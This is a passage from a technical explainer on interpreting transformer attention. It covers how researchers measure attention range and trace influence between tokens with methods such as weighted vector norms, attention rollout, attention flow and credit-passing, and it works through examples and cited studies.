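4. Subtract one average table from the other, and use a standard matrix decomposition to find the few directions in the queries and keys that account for the difference.

Lee and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. One set of prompts lists objects and the boxes that contain them, then asks which box holds, for example, the jam. A head could find the box by the word "jam" or by matching positions in the list, such as the second object with the second box. In Llama, they found separate directions for the two triggers, usually two or three for the order and nine or ten for the word. Swapping the order part of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping the word part also moved some, and swapping both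 moved most of it. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect.

Because the score is linear in the query, they can also report how much of it comes from order, how much from the word and how much from neither. The last number is useful because a heatmap doesn't show it, and in their example it is clearly not zero. In a similar experiment with lists of fruits, animals and other items, exchanging the category directions did not move all the attention either. The unexplained part could be a trigger nobody thought to test. If the order and word directions overlap, the split between them also depends somewhat on which one the calculation removes first. In small artificial models with more feature dimensions than the head had room for, the head packed the features into shared directions and the method no longer recovered them correctly.

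Both methods start from individual heads, which may not be the right unit. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each learned feature could combine several heads' maps. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features made less sense. They present this result as preliminary, but if it holds up, some links between tokens are spread over several heads and look faint or muddled in each head's map.

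### Accurate models without the expected pattern

A reader may also expect a certain pattern, fail to find it and conclude that the model can't be following the corresponding rule. Matching brackets is a good test of this inference because the natural method is agreed on. In "[()]", each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. A program keeps the open brackets on a stack, adding each new one to the top and removing it when it closes. A head that worked this way would attend to the bracket on top of the stack, and some earlier researchers had reported such heads.

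Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on sequences with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All the models predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their second-layer attention maps did not look like a stack, and the maps differed greatly between training runs. To measure these differences, Wen and colleagues took 40 runs that differed only in their random starting values and summed the squared differences between pairs of maps for the same sequence. The average was 2.20 for models with position encoding and 2.27 for models without it, compared with the 2.85 expected from completely random maps.

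They also proved that a two-layer model can solve the task with even attention in the second layer. The first layer marks each bracket with its type and depth. The second adds up all the value vectors with equal weights, and the vectors for an opening bracket and its partner cancel out. After "[([]", the inner pair cancels and leaves "[" at depth 1 and "(" at depth 2. The feed-forward block then only has to pick the deepest bracket left, so the next closing bracket must be ")". The second layer's attention map is a featureless wedge, and only the values and the feed-forward block distinguish one bracket from another. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be even and trained the rest, the model was more than 99% accurate.

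These results don't show that attention maps never reveal an algorithm. The models are tiny and trained on an artificial language, and when the researchers fixed the first layer to a simple form, the variation between runs fell to 0.24, so the maps can be consistent when the model has fewer options. The models were also trained on sequences shorter than 28 brackets and did noticeably worse on sequences of 400 to 500, so some of the odd maps may come from models that had not learned the full rule. Still, a missing stack pattern would have been a poor reason to predict failure on ordinary test sequences, and an even spread of attention does not mean that a head is idle. A better way to find out which rule a model follows is to test it on inputs for which the candidate rules give different answers, such as much longer or deeper sequences, and to compare its answers as well as its maps.

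## Measuring whether attention is short-range or long-range

An induction head works the same way whether the earlier "Aunt Sally" was ten tokens ago or ten thousand, so knowing a head's pattern isn't enough to determine how far back it attends. Researchers measure range in several ways, and the same head can be short-range on one measure and long-range on another. All of the measures are more reliable on maps with the attention sink removed, since weight on the first token otherwise counts as very distant attention.

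### Mean attention distance

The simplest measure multiplies each weight by the number of tokens between the query position i and the key position j, adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

mean distance = Σ aᵢⱼ (i − j) / Σ aᵢⱼ

If a row of an attention map has a weight of 0.6 on the previous token, 0.3 on the token 5 back and 0.1 on the token 40 back, the mean attention distance is 0.6 + 1.5 + 4 = 6.1 tokens. About two thirds of that comes from the smallest weight, and the token 6 back has no weight.

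Vig and Belinkov used this formula for GPT-2 small. They left out the weight on the first token but did not rescale the rows, so a row with 0.99 of its weight on the first token contributes very little to the average.

A mean distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. A query at position i that spreads its weight evenly over every token it can attend to, including itself, has a mean distance of (i − 1)/2. At position 2,001 this baseline is 1,000 tokens, so a head with no preference among tokens appears to specialise in distant text. A head with a mean distance of 400 at the same position favours nearby tokens, even though 400 sounds long-range. Averaged over all rows of a text of n tokens, the baseline is (n − 1)/4. In a sliding-window layer, it is about half the window once the query is past the first window.

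### Histograms, windows and peaks

*BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) looks for heads in Qwen3 models that can do without distant text. It turns several older ways of analysing attention into scores for single heads, and its formulas are convenient definitions.

**The distance histogram** keeps the whole distribution. For each distance d, it adds up the weight that the head gives to tokens exactly d back, over all rows:

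p(d) = (total weight at distance d) / (total weight at all distances)

The baseline falls with distance. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a head that spreads its weight evenly in every row puts about 13 times as much total weight at distance 0 as at distance 2,048. This is because every row includes distance 0, but only the later half of the rows include distance 2,048, and those rows divide their weight among the most tokens. Using only the last 256 rows makes the baseline flat up to distance 3,840, because all of them include every distance in that range.

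Most plots group distances into bins, and the bins often get wider with distance. A bin for distances 1,024 to 2,047 covers 1,024 tokens per row, while a bin for distances 4 to 7 covers four. The total in a bin shows how much attention weight falls within that range. Dividing the total by the bin's width gives the average weight per token, which shows whether the head attends more strongly to tokens at those distances.

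**Window mass** is the part of the histogram that falls within the most recent w tokens, counting the current one:

window mass = p(0) + p(1) + … + p(w − 1)

Ghaddar and colleagues used a window of 1,024 tokens on texts of about 32,000. If attention is spread evenly in the last row of a 32,768-token text, the window mass, or share of attention weight inside the window, is 3%. The average over all rows is 14%, because the early rows fit entirely inside the window. A head with a window mass of 10% in the last row therefore puts more weight on recent text than an even spread would, although 90% of its weight goes further back.

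**Peak distance** uses only the largest weight in a single row. Ghaddar and colleagues take the last token of the answer, find the token the head weights most, count how far back it is, and take the median over many examples. They convert this to a score of 1 − (median distance / window), with a minimum of 0. With a window of 1,024 tokens, a median of 300 gives 0.71, and anything beyond 1,024 gives 0.

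The formula does not exclude the first token. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.6 and the previous token 0.4. In a 32,000-token text, its peak is about 32,000 tokens back and its score is 0, the same as for a head that actually fetches distant content. The score is also unreliable for diffuse heads, because their largest weight is barely larger than the others and small random differences decide where the peak falls.

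### Retrieval scores

A retrieval score measures whether a head's weight falls on something useful, which the measures so far do not. It requires a text in which the right position is known. Typically, the tester hides a sentence (the "needle") in a long document and has the model repeat it. The score is the fraction of the copied tokens for which the head's largest weight falls on the token being copied. If the model copies ten tokens and the head's largest weight is on the right token for seven of them, the head scores 0.7. A head that picked positions at random in a document of 30,000 tokens would score about 0.00003.

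A related score uses attention weights instead of top positions and doesn't need the model to answer anything. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, put a copy of the same needle near each end of a long document. For each token in the later copy, they add up the head's attention weights on the earlier copy, then average these sums over the tokens. With a 20-token needle and 32,000 tokens of text, evenly spread attention would score about 0.0006.

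This version gives full credit for attending anywhere in the earlier copy, even to the wrong word. It also relies on repetition, so it will find induction heads but may miss a head that finds the answer to a question with no words in common. And if the first copy starts at the very first token, sink weight counts as retrieval. (Zhou and colleagues found low scores for most heads, so sinks probably did not inflate their results much.)

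Ghaddar and colleagues also use a test in which a block of random tokens appears four times. For each head, they measure the attention weight on the same token one block earlier and the weight on the token after it, standardise both across heads and take the larger. The test closely resembles Olsson and colleagues' induction test, but each block is a quarter of the text, or about 8,000 tokens, instead of 25. With 25-token blocks, a high score is not evidence of long-range attention. The printed induction formula uses the token before the earlier occurrence, but the description in words requires the token after it, so anyone reusing the test would need to check the formula.

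### Two heads with the same mean

Suppose one head spreads its weight evenly over distances of 1 to 39 tokens, and another gives half its weight to the previous token and half to the token 39 positions back. Both have a mean distance of 20 tokens.

| Measure | Even over 1 to 39 | Half at 1, half at 39 | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 20 | 20 | No |
| Histogram | 0.026 at each of 39 distances | 0.5 at each of two distances | Yes |
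| Weight within 10 tokens | 0.26 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Weight within 20 tokens | 0.51 | 0.50 | Hardly |
| Weight within 32 tokens | 0.82 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Peak distance | No clear peak | 1 or 39 | Unreliably |
| Weight on a needle token 39 back | 0.026 | 0.50 | Yes |

Of these measures, only the histogram separates the heads without a lucky choice of settings. Window mass separates them at most window sizes but fails near 20 tokens, so it is worth reporting for at least two sizes. The second head's peak moves from 1 token back to 39 if its weights change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. The needle test separates the heads only because the needle happens to be 39 tokens back. If it were 20 tokens back, the first head would score 0.026 and the second 0.

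Entropy also separates them, since the first head has 39 effective tokens and the second has 2. Mean distance and entropy together are therefore a cheap alternative to a histogram when there are hundreds of heads to screen. A head with a long mean distance and low entropy is reaching for something in particular. (The pair still can't distinguish a head that always attends 20 tokens back from one that attends 1 back in half the rows and 39 back in the other half.)

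### Early layers local, late layers global?

Vig and Belinkov found in 2019 that GPT-2 small attends furthest in its deepest layers. This fits what many readers expect, which is that early layers handle nearby text and late layers handle distant text.

Layers 0 and 1, however, had a higher mean distance than layers 2 to 4. Vig and Belinkov suggest that this is because many heads in the first two layers have high entropy. A head that spreads its attention evenly can have a high mean distance without focusing on distant tokens. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between distance and entropy was 0.61, so a plot of distance by layer partly reflects how diffuse the heads' attention is.

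The head with the greatest mean distance, 14.2 tokens, was in layer 5, near the middle of the network. Attention spread evenly over a sentence of average length, excluding the first token, would give a mean distance of about 6.5. This head also had one of the lowest entropies, 0.41, which is equivalent to an even spread over fewer than two tokens. It attends to words in repeated phrases, and the repetitions are often far apart. Heads also differed widely within a layer. In layer 0, one head attends mostly to the current token and another spreads its weight over all the preceding tokens, so the layer's average describes neither head.

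BERT shows a similar dip in the middle layers, at least on an indirect measure. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) took 128-token texts and measured the distance between positions where a head's output vectors were very similar, rather than using the attention weights. These pairs of positions were spread almost at random in layer 1, extremely close together in layer 6, and slightly further apart but still close in layer 11, the last.

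As a baseline, two random positions in a 128-token text are 43 tokens apart on average. The first layer shows almost no preference, so it looks long-range. In the last layer, Halevi and colleagues report an average distance below 50 for every head except head 8, which matches identical tokens across the whole text. Random pairs also average below 50, so the averages alone don't show that the other heads are short-range. Their histograms, which lean towards short distances, are better evidence.

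In image transformers, too, early layers do not automatically attend locally. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained small models with 8 layers of 8 heads on images divided into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. They measured distance as a fraction of the grid's diagonal, so attention spread evenly over the grid has a mean distance of about 0.42. With basic training on the CIFAR-100 image set, no head had a mean distance below 0.316. When they added CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, the most local head's mean distance fell to 0.021. In the model trained with CutMix and two other techniques, distance generally rose with depth.

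Another technique, AutoAugment, improved accuracy by about as much as CutMix did, but the most local head in the model trained with it stayed at 0.254. A model can therefore improve without developing local early layers. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

#### Full-attention language models in 2026

Zhou and colleagues give the clearest recent evidence for the part of the rule about later layers. They computed their retrieval score for two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one for coding and one for reasoning, each with 48 layers of 32 heads. In both models, most heads scored low, and the high-scoring ones were almost all in the later half of the network. Their own method limits most heads to a sliding window but gives the top 210 of the 1,536 heads access to the full context.

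They explain the pattern by what the vector at each position represents at different depths. In early layers, the vectors are still incorporating information from nearby tokens. They represent meaning stably enough for a head to match them over long distances only in later layers. This fits the mechanism of induction heads, which depend on the output of an earlier layer.

Early layers can still be long-range despite a lack of retrieval heads. One of the three retrieval heads that Zhou and colleagues examine in detail is in layer 2, the third of 48 layers. In a text of 32,000 tokens, their method keeps 4,540 tokens to cover 90% of this head's attention weight, so some of those tokens must lie outside the last 4,096. This head would count as long-range on most measures.

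How range grows with depth can also depend on the task. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) measures how far back Qwen3-8B attends when it follows a chain of dependent lines in a program. Attention reached at most 2 lines back in layers 16 to 18, then 3, 4, 6 and 7 lines back in layers 19 to 22 respectively. When two programs were interleaved, so that related lines were further apart, attention in layers 23 and 24 reached 10 lines back.

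The same study includes Ouro, which runs the same layers repeatedly. After additional training on 24-line chains, its attention reached 1 line back on the first pass, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and 5 on the fourth. Every pass uses the same weights, so different weights can't explain the increase. The results of earlier passes seem to let the same heads find tokens further away. Some of the growth in range with depth in ordinary models may have the same cause.

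Late layers can also depend heavily on recent text. *Evaluating Trajectory Features for Routing Final-Layer Attention* (2026) reports that, on books, limiting the last attention layer to 32 positions preserved 93.8% of its average benefit in Qwen3.5 and 54.8% in SmolLM3.

#### Hybrid models

The evidence on models that combine softmax attention with linear or recurrent layers is mixed. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) describes a model that selects linear or softmax attention for different tokens. Its selections suggest that it builds local connections in earlier layers and gradually switches to global ones in deeper layers. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the type of attention selected, not from distances in an attention map.

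*Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that the few full-attention layers in hybrid models gave a larger share of their attention to the most recent tokens than the full-attention layers of ordinary models did. This held for all the models and languages compared, regardless of the layer. The rule would not predict this result, and it is surprising because designers usually keep these layers for exact retrieval over long distances. The paper suggests that hybrid models may leave local tasks to full attention, but notes that the same layers could still perform long-range retrieval.

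Sinks could produce a difference like this without any change in what the heads do. Some hybrids, such as Qwen3-Next, have output gates, which can take over the sink's role. These hybrids would look more local than an ungated model in the raw maps, so the comparison has to exclude the sink from both.

The evidence that late layers attend to distant tokens is stronger than the evidence that early layers attend locally. Heads that retrieve distant content seem to be more common in later layers, but a late layer can still have many local heads, and the last layer may get most of its benefit from a few dozen tokens. Early layers are often diffuse rather than local, and mean distance doesn't distinguish a diffuse head from a selective long-range one. The studies also measure different things, including attention weights, similarity of outputs and weight on a repeated needle, so some of their disagreements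 may come from the measures rather than the models.

### Heads that reach far only when needed

Suppose a head attends to the previous token in 99 rows out of 100, and to a token 3,000 positions back in the remaining row. Its mean distance is 31 tokens, the same as for a head that spreads its weight evenly over distances 1 to 61. Its median distance is 1, and 99% of its attention falls within a 1,024-token window. A ranking by window mass would therefore place it among the most local heads, although it could be the head that retrieves the notice period from a distant clause in a rental contract.

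A larger sample of the same kind of text gives a more precise average but leaves the head just as hard to spot. It is more useful to count the rows with more than half their weight outside the window, and then read some of them. Such rows make up 1% of the total for this head and none for the even head. If they all occur where the text repeats a name or answers a question, that is a good indication of what the head does.

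Averaging over a layer hides such heads even more, as does averaging the weights themselves. Ghaddar and colleagues similarly argue against deciding layer by layer which parts of a model need the whole text, because the same layer can contain heads with local and global roles.

Even heads that retrieve well do not have one typical spread. Zhou and colleagues show a retrieval head's weights for two kinds of query. For the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, about 8,000 tokens were needed to cover 90% of the weight, because many earlier tokens had a related meaning. For a question about a single hidden fact, two tokens covered 96.6%. Heads also differ greatly from each other. This table shows how many tokens their method keeps to cover 90% of the weight for three retrieval heads in the coding model, at three text lengths:

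| Head | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 19 | 4,540 | 10,468 | 9,858 |
| Layer 24, head 25 | 13,836 | 24,621 | 39,614 |
| Layer 43, head 31 | 55 | 21 | 42 |

At 64,000 tokens, the second head needs more than a thousand times as many tokens as the third. On a heatmap, the third might appear as a few bright cells and the second as a faint haze.

Attention range also depends on the text and the task, so a result from one task may not hold for another. In *Neural Attention Search Linear*, head 2 of layer 16 used more linear attention on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, and more softmax attention on computer code. *ACC* (2026) compares attention before and after training a model on long records of AI agents at work. For each layer, it groups the attention weights by distance and subtracts the average before training from the average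 after. The three layers that changed most were 36, 30 and 42 on a task that required following links in a graph, but 15, 45 and 17 on one that required finding one item among several similar ones in a long conversation.

Zhou and colleagues, however, describe head behaviour as highly stable across inputs, and consider one long text enough to identify the retrieval heads. The two claims are compatible. Zhou and colleagues found that the same heads score highly when the same kind of needle test is run on different documents. That makes the test repeatable, but it does not show that a head attends over the same distance in a story, a program and a conversation. It also does not show that a low-scoring head never retrieves anything, since the test covers only repeated text. Ghaddar and colleagues also warn that a head's range may change once other heads lose access to distant tokens.

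For these reasons, it is best to report range separately for each head and each type of input. Suppose the head that sometimes attends 3,000 tokens back does so in one out of 1,000 rows from a novel, but in nine out of ten rows where the model is answering a question about a contract. Its mean distance is 4 tokens in the novel and 2,700 in the answers. In a sample of 100,000 rows from the novel and 100 from the answers, the combined mean is about 7 tokens, which makes the head look local.

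## From attention weights to influence between input tokens

An attention weight is only a rough measure of how much one token affects another, though the measures of range so far treat it as exact. The weight doesn't include the size of the vector it multiplies, and above the first layer that vector mixes information from many tokens.

### Counting what a weight carries

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector that it scales:

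‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(xⱼ) = (xⱼW_V + b_V)W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from query position i to key position j, and xⱼ is the vector at j. W_V and b_V turn that vector into a value vector, and W_O turns the value vector into a vector the head can add to the residual stream. The double bars stand for length. The formula includes W_O because W_O can shrink a long value vector to almost nothing.

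By this measure, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much this matters by running BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean, so the correction is modest for most tokens, but it is large for sinks. For BERT's separator marker, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vectors tended to be short where the weights were high. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were not consistently lower, so a heatmap tends to overstate what words like "the" and "of" contribute.

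Translation offers an independent check, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a translation system and, for each English word, picked the German word with the highest attention weight or the highest weighted length. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths, compared with 21.0% for a dedicated alignment program. The choice of layer mattered much more than the choice of measure, since the average error over all layers was 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with lengths. These figures come from matching German words to the English word the system had just read. When German words were matched to the English word it was about to write, the best layer's error was 41.4% even with lengths.

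Ranking tokens by the length of their contributions ignores direction. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). The first two cancel, so the head's output is (0, 1), exactly the third token's contribution, but that token ranks last by length. Measuring how far each contribution points along the output gives 0, 0 and 1 instead. These scores describe the final mix well but poorly predict the effect of removing a token's contribution. Removing the first vector would make the output (−3, 1), a much bigger change than removing the third would cause.

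The same problem arises between heads. If one head adds a vector of length 0.3 from some token and another head adds its exact opposite, the two cancel and the token contributes nothing to the layer's output. To measure a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add the heads' vectors and then measure the length of the sum.

### Different maps with the same output

A head can also produce the same output from different attention maps. For example, if a head's value vectors have only one entry and three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give an output of 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) also give 2, and so do equal weights. The rest of the model therefore receives the same number whether the head attends mostly to the two outer tokens, mostly to the middle one, or equally to all three.

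In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove that, in general, different attention weights can produce the same output when the text is longer than the head dimension, the number of entries in a value vector. With a head dimension of 64, the output gives 64 equations for the weights in a row. A row with more than 64 weights has more unknowns than equations, so the weights can change in some directions without changing the output.

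Attention weights must be positive and sum to one, which rules out some of the alternatives, but not many. Requiring the weights to sum to one adds a single equation. For a row of 8,192 weights and a head dimension of 64, this reduces the number of free directions from at least 8,128 to at least 8,127. Requiring positive weights limits how far the row can move in each direction, but this limit is tight only where weights are already close to zero. Brunner and colleagues' proof already includes both conditions, and all three rows in the example meet them.

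Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, make the better objection that the head must also be able to produce the alternative map from queries and keys. If queries and keys each have 64 entries, the table of scores has a rank of at most 64, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most 64 of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify film reviews. They took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and, for each one, built 1,000 alternative maps that left one head's output unchanged. Every alternative needed a table of scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

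They built these maps at random, so the experiment doesn't rule out alternatives that a real head could produce, and they still think the weights may not be unique. But the experiment does suggest that counting free directions greatly overstates how many other maps a real head could have produced.

Another response is to keep only the part of each row that affects the output, which Brunner and colleagues call effective attention. In the example, this turns all three rows into (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which is unique but sums to 0.86 rather than one. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, change the calculation so that the sum stays at one, and all three rows become an even spread. They also argue that their version never produces negative weights, which would be hard to read as shares of attention. But in the same example, it turns the row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) into (0.82,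 0.33, −0.15).

Effective attention is still somewhat useful as a check. In BERT's middle layers, it removed the peak on the separator marker, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths. On texts shorter than the head dimension, it was identical to ordinary attention.

Non-uniqueness doesn't make the map wrong about where the head put its weight, because the model did compute those weights and no others. It does weaken the step from a particular map to an explanation of the output. (Trained models with deliberately misleading maps raise a further problem for such explanations.)

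### What a position holds above the first layer

Each vector entering the first layer comes from one token and its position. Attention then adds information from other positions, and the next layer combines the resulting vectors again. A bright cell in layer 20 therefore links two positions whose vectors may contain information from many tokens. In Luger and colleagues' example, the vector for "a" held information about Zambia.

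Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, using 408 texts averaging 58 tokens each. For each position in each layer, they used gradients to calculate how much the vector would respond to a tiny change in each input token. They then divided each response by the total over all the input tokens.

| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share from the position's own token | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
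| Positions where another token has a larger share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

If all tokens contributed equally, each would account for about 1.7%, so a position's own token typically contributes about six times the average even after the last layer. The nearest neighbours contributed more than distant tokens at every layer, but the share from tokens more than ten positions away grew in the later ones.

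Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to turn each final vector back into its input vector. The closest match among the tokens of the same text was the right one 93% of the time. This is compatible with a share of 10.7%, because a small but distinctive trace can be enough to pick one token out of 58. Column labels on a deep layer's heatmap are therefore usually correct, but they omit the other tokens that contribute to each vector.

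The percentages depend on the method. Kobayashi and colleagues object that a gradient, like an attention weight, leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies. If an output contains 0.1 times some input vector, the gradient is 0.1 whether that vector is long or short. The figures also come from a model in which tokens can attend in both directions. With causal masking, early positions have far fewer tokens to mix with than later ones, so an average over positions would combine very different cases.

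### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, offer two ways to trace deep attention back to the input tokens. The simpler one, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of a position's content that comes from another position. The residual stream also carries each vector forward without any attention, so they average every map with the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

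A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W is the layer's attention map, usually averaged over its heads. Rollout then multiplies the adjusted maps together, starting from the first layer:

R₁ = A₁, and Rₗ = AₗRₗ₋₁ for each later layer l

Each row of Rₗ sums to one and estimates how much every input token contributes to one position after layer l.

Take a text of three tokens. In layer 1, the rows of the map are (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). In layer 2, the third row is (0, 0.9, 0.1). The third position gives the first token no weight in either layer. Rollout for the third position works like this:

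1. Averaging the layer 1 map with the identity gives the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.25, 0.75).
2. Averaging layer 2's third row with the identity gives (0, 0.45, 0.55).
3. Using those three numbers to mix the adjusted layer 1 rows gives 0 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.45 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.55 × (0, 0.25, 0.75) = (0.18, 0.41, 0.41).

In layer 1, position 2 takes 0.4 of its content from token 1, and in layer 2, position 3 takes 0.45 of its content from position 2. Rollout multiplies these two fractions to give token 1 an influence of 0.18 on position 3, all of it through position 2.

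The even split between attention and the residual stream is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If attention supplies a share r of each new vector, the influence of token 1 is 0.9r × 0.8r, or 0.72r². This is 0.18 when r is 0.5, but about 0.007 when r is 0.1. Longer routes depend on r even more, because each step multiplies by it again. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what rollout's rules imply, not for the exact changes in a model's vectors.

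Rollout also ignores the lengths of the value vectors. Suppose that at position 2 in layer 1, the vector from token 1 has length 0.1 and the position's own vector has length 2. The weighted lengths are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so token 1 supplies only 17% of the total length, although it has 80% of the attention weight. Using that share instead of the weight lowers token 1's influence on the third position from 0.18 to 0.04.

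### Attention flow, and tests of both methods

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the same adjusted maps as a network of pipes, with the attention weights as their capacities. An input token's influence on the chosen position is the most that can flow between them. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the route from position 3 through position 2 to token 1, with capacities of 0.45 and 0.4, can carry at most 0.4.

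| Influence on the third position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 attention weights | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The flow values add up to 1.65 because the method calculates each token's maximum separately, so they are not shares. Flow reduces the strength of long routes much less than rollout does. A route with ten steps of 0.5 has a strength of 0.5 under flow and about 0.001 under rollout.

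To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the rank correlation between these changes and each method's scores, averaged across 2,000 sentences.

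| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are both clearly better than the attention weights. But the weights from the first layer, before information from different tokens has mixed, do almost as well as rollout through the whole network. The advantage of rollout and flow also nearly disappeared on another model, a version of DistilBERT trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared that model's last-layer scores with input gradients and found correlations of 0.09 for weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

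Neither test used causal masking, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models with a mask both methods will favour early tokens. This bias can be severe for rollout. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every later row in a 12-layer model gives the first token 57% of its weight, the average Vig and Belinkov found in GPT-2 small, then after averaging with the identity, each layer sends 28.5% of the remaining share to the first token. After 12 layers, 0.715¹², or less than 2%, is left for all the other tokens. Rollout would then attribute almost everything to the first token, although the model takes little content from it. Rollout on raw maps is therefore close to useless in a causal model, and the sink has to be removed before the maps are multiplied.

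Abnar and Zuidema suggest correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. This would reduce the general advantage of early tokens, but it would not remove sinks, which get far more than an even share of attention.

*AtMan* (2023), which introduces a method based on changing attention inside the model, tested rollout on a text-generating model. The experimenters appended the answer to the prompt and added up the rollout scores from the answer's positions. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan. On images, much of the rollout score fell on the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but one would expect the result from the arithmetic.

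Flow is also slow to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes 10,000 times as much. *AtMan* dismisses it as too computationally demanding for large language models.

### Adding values, normalisation and feed-forward layers

Both methods include only attention and the residual stream, but the feed-forward blocks can amplify what a head adds or cancel it. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, removed heads from a video model and measured how much the vectors changed. Right after attention, the change had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the head's importance for the task. After the feed-forward block in the same layer, the correlation was 0.21. This is still weak, but it suggests that some of a head's importance depends on what that block does with the head's output.

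Rollout also doesn't take the model's prediction into account. If an image contains two dogs of different breeds, rollout tends to highlight both, even when the question is why the model named one of them. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews a method by Chefer and colleagues that starts from the predicted class and passes relevance back through attention, residual connections and non-linear steps, keeping the total relevance constant at each step. In the review's example, the method isolates the dog that the model named.

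A token can also matter by changing where a head attends. GPT-2 small usually completes the prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". The second "Bob" acts through a chain of heads to change the query at the end of the prompt, which shifts attention away from "Bob". Rollout, flow and weighted lengths take the attention map as given, so they don't measure how the second "Bob" changed it.

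Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, built UNPACK, a method for counting such effects. It first measures how much each head and feed-forward block raises the score of the predicted word. It then passes this amount back as credit, first to the positions or neurons the component drew on and then to the earlier components that shaped its queries, keys and values. It repeats this until all the credit reaches the input tokens. Credit can be negative, which shows that a token counted against an answer. Normalisation makes the credit harder to divide because the model divides each vector by a measure of its overall size, which depends on all the contributions at once. UNPACK holds this divisor fixed at its value in the actual run.

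Chen and colleagues tested six variants on 100 prompts like the one about Alice and Bob, for which other researchers had already worked out what each important head does. The three variants that passed credit back only through the keys ranked "Alice" as the most influential token in 1% to 21% of prompts. The variants that also used queries and values did so in 51% to 97%. In several variants, the main competitor was the start token, which received credit because it acts as an attention sink. The best variant avoided this by weighting each value vector by how closely its direction matched that of the head's output. In the heads that copy the name, the start token's value vector was nearly at right angles to the output, while the one from "Alice" pointed in almost the same direction as the output.

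High credit for "Alice" is not very surprising, since the model copies the name from there. A more demanding test measured which tokens supported the wrong answer, "Bob". With the best variant, the first "Bob" received 22.2% of the credit and the second only 7.3%. In control sentences with three different names, the name in the position of the second "Bob" received 23.9% of the credit when the model predicted that same name. The repetition therefore cancelled most of the support that the second "Bob" would otherwise have given to its own name. The first "Bob" also received more credit than the second in all five of the larger and smaller Pythia models that Chen and colleagues tried, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

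The method has arbitrary settings of its own, such as giving queries, keys and values equal credit. Chen and colleagues tested it only on this type of sentence. It describes the computation in one run and doesn't measure what would happen if something changed. It also needs much more computation than rollout, and Chen and colleagues expect that models with more than 10 billion parameters may require a faster version.

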